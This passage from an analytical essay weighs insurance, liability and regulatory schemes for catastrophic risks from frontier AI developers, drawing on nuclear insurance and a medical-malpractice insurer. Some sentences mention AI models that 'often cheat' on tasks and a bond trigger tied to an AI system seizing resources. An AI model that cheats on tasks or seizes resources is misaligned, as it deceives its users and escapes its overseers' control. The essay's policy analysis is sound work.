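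Suppose one insurer covers five developers, and each has a 1% chance a year of an accident that does $1 billion in harm. A new safeguard would halve that chance. While no developer has the safeguard, juries find the developer negligent after one accident in ten, so the insurer expects to pay 5 × 1% × 10% × $1 billion, or $5 million a year.

Then one developer adopts the safeguard, and courts begin to expect it of everyone. The other four are now negligent whenever they have an accident, and the insurer's expected payout rises to about $40 million.

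| | Expected yearly payout, negligence | Expected yearly payout, strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| No developer has the safeguard | $5 million | $50 million |
| One has it and courts expect it of all | $40.5 million | $45 million |
| All five have it | $2.5 million | $25 million |

The insurer could avoid the jump by getting all five to adopt the safeguard at once. Under negligence, it would still save only $2.5 million a year, even though the expected harm would fall by $25 million. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year in total, it would be worth the cost to society, but the insurer would have no reason to pay for it. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for every accident regardless of the industry's standards, so it would save the full $25 million.

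Trout therefore expects a sole insurer under negligence law to make every developer meet the existing standard but to have much less interest in raising it. It might oppose a developer that wanted to go further. An insurer that covered only that developer wouldn't mind, because someone else would pay the other four developers' claims. Trout adds that a sole insurer might welcome stricter standards if claims were already very high or hard to predict.

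CRICO helped raise the standard that negligence law would hold its own customers to, even though doctors who broke the new rules would be easier to sue. It was already paying heavily for the accidents the rules were meant to prevent, so it had much more to gain than the insurer in the example. It also came close to getting everyone to change at once, since all nine hospitals adopted the rules on the same day. An insurer of AI developers that has never paid for a catastrophe would find it harder to see what it would gain from stricter rules.

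### Developers and the businesses that use their models

Schwarcz and Wolff describe the present insurance market for frontier developers better than Trout does. Trout's conditions are mostly absent, because insurers have little money at stake in a catastrophe and the richest developers can insure themselves. He doesn't expect this to change without government intervention. His account is more useful as a guide to what a different market might achieve, though one nuclear insurer is too little evidence for a reliable prediction about such a market.

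A business that uses AI but doesn't develop it is in a position more like the anesthesiologist's. For example, a small company that sells hospitals an agent for scheduling operations, built on an OpenAI model, will probably have to show proof of insurance before the hospitals sign. The company also can't pass much of the risk back to OpenAI, whose standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under those terms, if the company paid $40,000 and the agent's mistakes cost it $2 million in damages, it could recover at most $40,000. (Developers often make an exception for copyright and similar claims.) The company needs insurance for the rest, so a discount on its premiums would matter to it.

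CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That could well be true of the scheduling company, but it isn't true of OpenAI or Anthropic, which have kept operating with much less cover than they might need. Demand for AI cover from ordinary businesses looks strong. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

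An insurer could require the scheduling company to log everything its agent does, or to keep the agent out of patients' medical records. But the history of cyber insurance is most relevant here, because the insurer would have thousands of small customers using AI in different ways, each paying too little to justify a visit from an engineer, and competitors would offer them a shorter questionnaire. Insurers have the most leverage over customers like these, but Trout expects them to add the least there, since small policies get less attention and hospitals would soon drop an agent that double-booked their surgeons.

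Insurers could probably still do some good. Everyday AI failures are common enough for an insurer to learn from its claims, and a certificate such as AIUC-1 is much better than a questionnaire that the customer fills in alone.

These insurers might also put pressure on developers indirectly. If they charged more to cover agents built on models that often cheat, the developers of those models would lose customers. Underwriters could use Gray Swan's public test of cheating as a starting point for setting those prices. At least one large insurer, AXA XL, has so far avoided setting such prices. Its add-on for generative AI covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

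Even if other insurers took up the idea, they would push developers mainly toward models that work reliably for paying customers. The scheduling company's insurer would pay nothing if a terrorist used the same model to design a pathogen, so it has no reason to ask how well OpenAI's bioweapons filters work.

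## What would have to be built for insurers to discipline AI developers?

To give insurers a stake in preventing catastrophes, a government would have to require AI developers to insure against them, and someone would have to be able to sell that insurance. The United States achieved both for nuclear power, and most proposals for AI borrow from its approach.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, electric utilities didn't want to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers didn't want to cover a kind of accident that had never happened. Congress resolved this in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires plant operators to carry insurance but caps what they can owe after an accident.

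The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces the insurance rules. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site needs $500 million of private cover for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, including owners who had nothing to do with it. They may also owe a 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total in billions of dollars is

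0.5 + (95 × 0.158 × 1.05) ≈ 16.3

CSIS and Trout et al. both describe the government as a third layer. But Congress has only committed to deciding whether victims need more help, which is a weaker promise than an insurance policy. The second layer would also pay slowly. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, an owner pays at most about $24.7 million per reactor per year for one accident, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

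An operator must keep adequate insurance, because the NRC may suspend or revoke its license if it doesn't. It can't shop around for a lenient insurer, because only one pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells the first layer. ANI's engineers inspect the plants, and ANI also administers the second layer. In 2025, the average site paid about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the limit. For catastrophic AI risks, insurers mentioned 6–10% to Trout, which is at least 20 times the nuclear rate.

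The scheme worked well enough after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, and some did. The insurers paid about $71 million, roughly half of what the first layer then held, though the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. No American nuclear accident has reached the second layer.

The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). When one utility ignored INPO's warnings about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating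 officer lost their jobs. The NRC had shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been asleep in the control room, and it was still keeping the plant closed when the industry's self-regulation produced this result.

Kierans and colleagues call nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though they accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks are less clear. I think money is another difference. The $16.3 billion that 95 reactors provide is less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and would cover about 3% of a $500 billion catastrophe. Five developers would have to promise about $3 billion each to match it.

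Harm from AI would also be harder to trace than a radioactive leak. Instruments can detect a leak and show which plant it came from, and the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that people may not even agree on what counts as an insurable "AI incident."

### Making developers buy catastrophe cover

Trout thinks an insurance mandate could easily be useless. If a law made thousands of AI companies each carry $100 million of coverage for all sorts of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and otherwise wait for claims before studying the risk. Google would use its own captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers.

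The insurance mandate that Trout prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover, and the policy couldn't exclude attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating and couldn't be a pure captive, which a company owns to insure its own risks. This is stricter than nuclear law, which lets an operator show that it has enough resources of its own instead of buying insurance.

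No insurer sells such a policy. Trout's industry contacts suggested that a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a steep price, but he expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government threaten to force insurers into a joint underwriting association, like the one that covered Massachusetts doctors. Developers could avoid its high premiums by setting up a mutual insurer first.

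The mandate would add little to the money available to victims of the richest developers. Anthropic, for example, could pay $2 billion from its own cash many times over. But the mandate would also put $2 billion of an insurer's money at risk, giving the insurer a reason to send engineers and ask for incident records. That would supply some of the missing claims data and most of the missing leverage over developers.

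The insurer's leverage would come from its power to refuse cover, which the developer would legally need to operate, rather than from the price. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A discount as large as the one Massachusetts anesthesiologists got would save the developer about $86 million of that, less than a tenth of the cost of the $1 billion precaution in the earlier examples.

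An insurer seems unlikely to use this power to refuse coverage. If there were only one insurer, its refusal would mean that a private company was closing down Anthropic or OpenAI. Politicians would press it to give way, and Trout himself says that halting AI development because nobody will insure it would be a pyrrhic victory. An insurer could still demand small changes, but to insist on an expensive one, it would probably need a regulator's backing, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

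Trout also considers whether insurers would lobby to reduce their customers' liability, and whether private oversight would leave the government with no expertise of its own. On lobbying, he cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced the state tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. He takes the concern about government expertise more seriously, but answers that private rules can be a trial run for public ones, since insurers have sometimes developed a safety technology and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags.

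### A mutual owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that developers insure each other through a mutual insurer. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani don't expect much from ordinary lawsuits, which mostly end in settlements written by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

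A mutual insurer owned by AI developers is the proposal that most resembles CRICO, the insurer that Harvard's hospitals shared, because each member would lose money when another member's model caused harm. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who employ most of the people able to judge these systems. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, and that even skeptics of regulation by insurance think well of mutuals.

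A mutual might also help with the problem that made Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone. A rule that binds every member at once doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. (If the rule limited what members could release, they would need an antitrust exemption.)

If AI developers insured each other through a mutual, they would be writing rules for themselves. Trout and colleagues say a mutual would be independent enough of any single member to act as a check on the industry. That seems right when one developer is much more careless than the rest. If all of them would rather race, nobody inside the mutual has a reason to stop them. Under negligence law, they would even save money by keeping the standard low.

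Nuclear operators also found it easier to be open with each other. In the 1980s most utilities sold power in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so one that admitted a near miss didn't lose customers to the others. An AI developer that reported an incident in full might show competitors what its unreleased models can do. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that large American law firms compete fiercely and still jointly run mutual insurers. That is a fair reply, but a law firm that describes a missed deadline reveals much less to its competitors.

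The mutual could pay out only what its members put in. Without a mandate, a developer that disliked the rules could leave or never join.

All three people who proposed the non-profit mutual work for AIUC, and Fortune (2025) quoted Kvist saying that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". The mutual wouldn't be AIUC's own product, but it would need standards, audits and underwriters, which AIUC sells. But Trout was already arguing for compulsory catastrophe insurance in 2024, when he was an independent researcher.

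### Selling the risk to investors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that if insurers don't have enough money to cover an AI catastrophe, investors might provide it through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors buy the bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payout doesn't depend on the insurer's finances.

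Investors want a good deal more than their expected loss, especially when a risk is new. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a premium for uncertainty of four to six times that, so the developer would pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10–14% of the sum covered

If five developers each spent $10 million a year on insurance, their combined $50 million would buy about $350–500 million of cover. This estimate is meant as a floor, and the same source suggests the market could reach $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would be only a quarter of the $20 billion judgment in Trout's test.

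The bonds are meant to improve safety by making developers pay more if they score worse on an independent index. The sums look too small for this to matter much, since a developer would hardly notice its payment doubling from $10 million to $20 million.

Someone also has to decide when a catastrophe has happened and payment is due. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, is faster, but that event may not indicate a catastrophe. Paying when losses across the whole industry pass a certain level avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

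Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't move the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably drive down AI stocks just as the bonds lost their value. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could also bet against those stocks. I think the problem Trout and colleagues raise is more serious. Developers know far more about their models than bond buyers do, so somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Bondholders also have no equivalent of Holzer, who could go to the Harvard chiefs of anesthesia and ask them to change how their departments worked.

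### Making rivals share the bill

If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, Friedman would make all the other developers pay the rest, with larger shares for those whose size and computing power made them riskier. He takes the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

Suppose there are five developers with $150 billion each, and one is considering the precaution that costs $1 billion and halves a 1% yearly chance of $500 billion in harm. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves that developer only $0.75 billion a year in expected damages, so it declines. But if the harm occurred, its four rivals would now have to pay the other $350 billion, or $87.5 billion each. The precaution would therefore save each rival about $0.44 billion a year, or $1.75 billion in total. They could cover the developer's $0.25 billion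 shortfall and still come out $1.5 billion ahead.

Shared liability alone therefore doesn't make the careless developer more careful. It works only if the rivals can find out that the precaution is missing and get the developer to take it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to protect them when they do. But a developer whose competitors told it to slow down would suspect their motives.

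One worry is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will help to pay. Friedman's main answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he notes that the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or that a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. The law could instead set a lower threshold for charging the rivals and treat their money as a loan.

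The $750 billion in the example may also not be available when victims need it, because a catastrophe bad enough to bankrupt one developer would probably reduce the value of the others. Even the full amount would cover only 7.5% of a $10 trillion harm. Friedman also accepts that his scheme does nothing if courts rarely hold the first developer liable, so victims would still have to trace the harm to that developer and win in court.

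### Strict liability and its cost

Strict liability would help victims win, because they would no longer have to prove carelessness. The lack of an agreed standard of care would then matter much less, and a monopoly insurer would lose its reason to keep standards low. But victims would still have to find the right defendant, and that defendant would have no more money to pay damages than before.

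The law professor Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. He notes in the abstract of his *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health or other insurance. Strict liability would make AI companies insure many of the same injuries again, and customers would pay for this through higher prices. If the rule prevented $10 million of injuries a year but added $15 million to insurance costs, the public would lose overall.

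This is a good objection for everyday injuries to an AI company's customers. It is weaker for catastrophes, where preventing even a small part of the harm could be worth far more than the duplicated premiums. Many of the victims would also never have paid for the product, and their own insurance might fail or exclude the event.

Trout would combine strict liability with two features of nuclear law. Only the developer would be liable, so that insurers' money isn't spread over suits against everyone in the supply chain, and its liability would be capped. In 2024 he thought raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. He also wanted the cap well above what a developer could pay. At the time, $200 billion met that condition for the startups, but it is only about 13% of Anthropic's value when it went public. For the richest developers, such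 a cap would now reduce what they stand to lose.

### A federal backstop

Only a government could pay for some catastrophes. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on AI losses before activating it. Developers and their insurers would pay first. CSIS mentions a sketch with roughly $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the government covering losses beyond that.

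Trout and colleagues prefer this to the model of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. That law got insurers to cover terrorism again after September 11, but the paper calls it a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it made people less careful.

A backstop would supply money but none of the other links in the anesthesia chain. It could also make developers more careless if it came with a cap on liability like the nuclear industry's. With a $20 billion cap, the $1 billion precaution would save a developer only $0.1 billion a year under strict liability, however rich the developer was.

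The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a backstop can change behavior long before it pays out. The better argument is that taxpayers are already exposed, because the government would have to help after a disaster anyway. An explicit backstop would at least let the government ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements and contributions from developers, and note that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit.

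Congress would have to define the trigger carefully. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's claim of roughly $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

Another group of proposals leaves insurance out. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private companies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether developers achieve them. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs, starting in July 2027. An IVO's approval would count in a developer's favor in court. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

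Weil objects that the developers would choose and pay their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies shopped around for a rating agency that would approve their securities, and the agencies that depended on their business became lenient. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. He thinks this still works because a faulty product would hurt the manufacturers' own customers, but the people an AI system endangers often aren't the developer's customers.

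CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public license, and the Connecticut and Ohio proposals bar IVO staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This answers only part of the objection, because an examiner with no shares in a developer may still want to be hired again next year. CSIS argues more persuasively that insurers could use the IVOs' findings and still have their own money at risk. Its paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea.

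Weil's case for compulsory insurance is strong for harms that an insurer could pay for. For extreme catastrophes, he concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the loss would bankrupt it, so he would keep public oversight of those risks. One advantage he claims for compulsory insurance is that the government wouldn't need to judge which models are safe, but it would still have to do so for the worst risks.

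His partial answer is that tighter security, better containment and closer monitoring of agents reduce both kinds of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since a far worse accident might start with the same sort of failure. It is less clear that an insurer worried about ordinary claims would care much about bioweapons filters.

### Direct regulation

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. It doesn't need a victim who can trace the harm, a record of past claims or a defendant with enough money. It could also support the other repairs by requiring developers to keep logs and report near misses. Governments also have legal powers that no insurer has. CSIS notes that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

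*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems* (Eastland, 2026) reported on December 1 that the heads of both companies had renewed their calls for lawmakers and the industry to rein in AI development. The companies may have mixed motives, since they can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

The usual reply is that regulators are too slow and know too little, which is a real problem but applies to insurers too. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires audits only above a certain model size, which would miss the danger once smaller models could do the same things. Agencies also struggle to match the developers' expertise and pay. An insurer that misjudges a developer may not find out until after the catastrophe.

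Trout and Weil both say that insurance can't replace regulation of the worst risks. The nuclear precedent supports this, because the NRC could close a plant whether or not its insurers were worried. For catastrophes, a regulator with the power to stop a training run or a release seems essential, and a mandate or a mutual would be a useful addition.

The table rates each repair by how far it would supply the missing links in the case of a catastrophe.

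| Repair | Traceable injury | Claims data | Agreed standard | Checkable safeguard | Ability to pay | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe cover | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | About $2 billion per developer | Yes, if the insurer dares to refuse cover |
| Developers' mutual | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | What members put in | Yes, if membership is compulsory |
| Catastrophe bonds | No | No | Partly | Partly | $350–500 million at first | Very little |
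| Shared residual liability | No | No | Partly | No | Up to the industry's combined means | Through rivals |
| Strict liability | No | No | Mostly unnecessary | No | No | No |
| Federal backstop | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the government attaches conditions |
| Licensed verifiers | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Through the license or the courts |
| Direct regulation | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Through the regulator |
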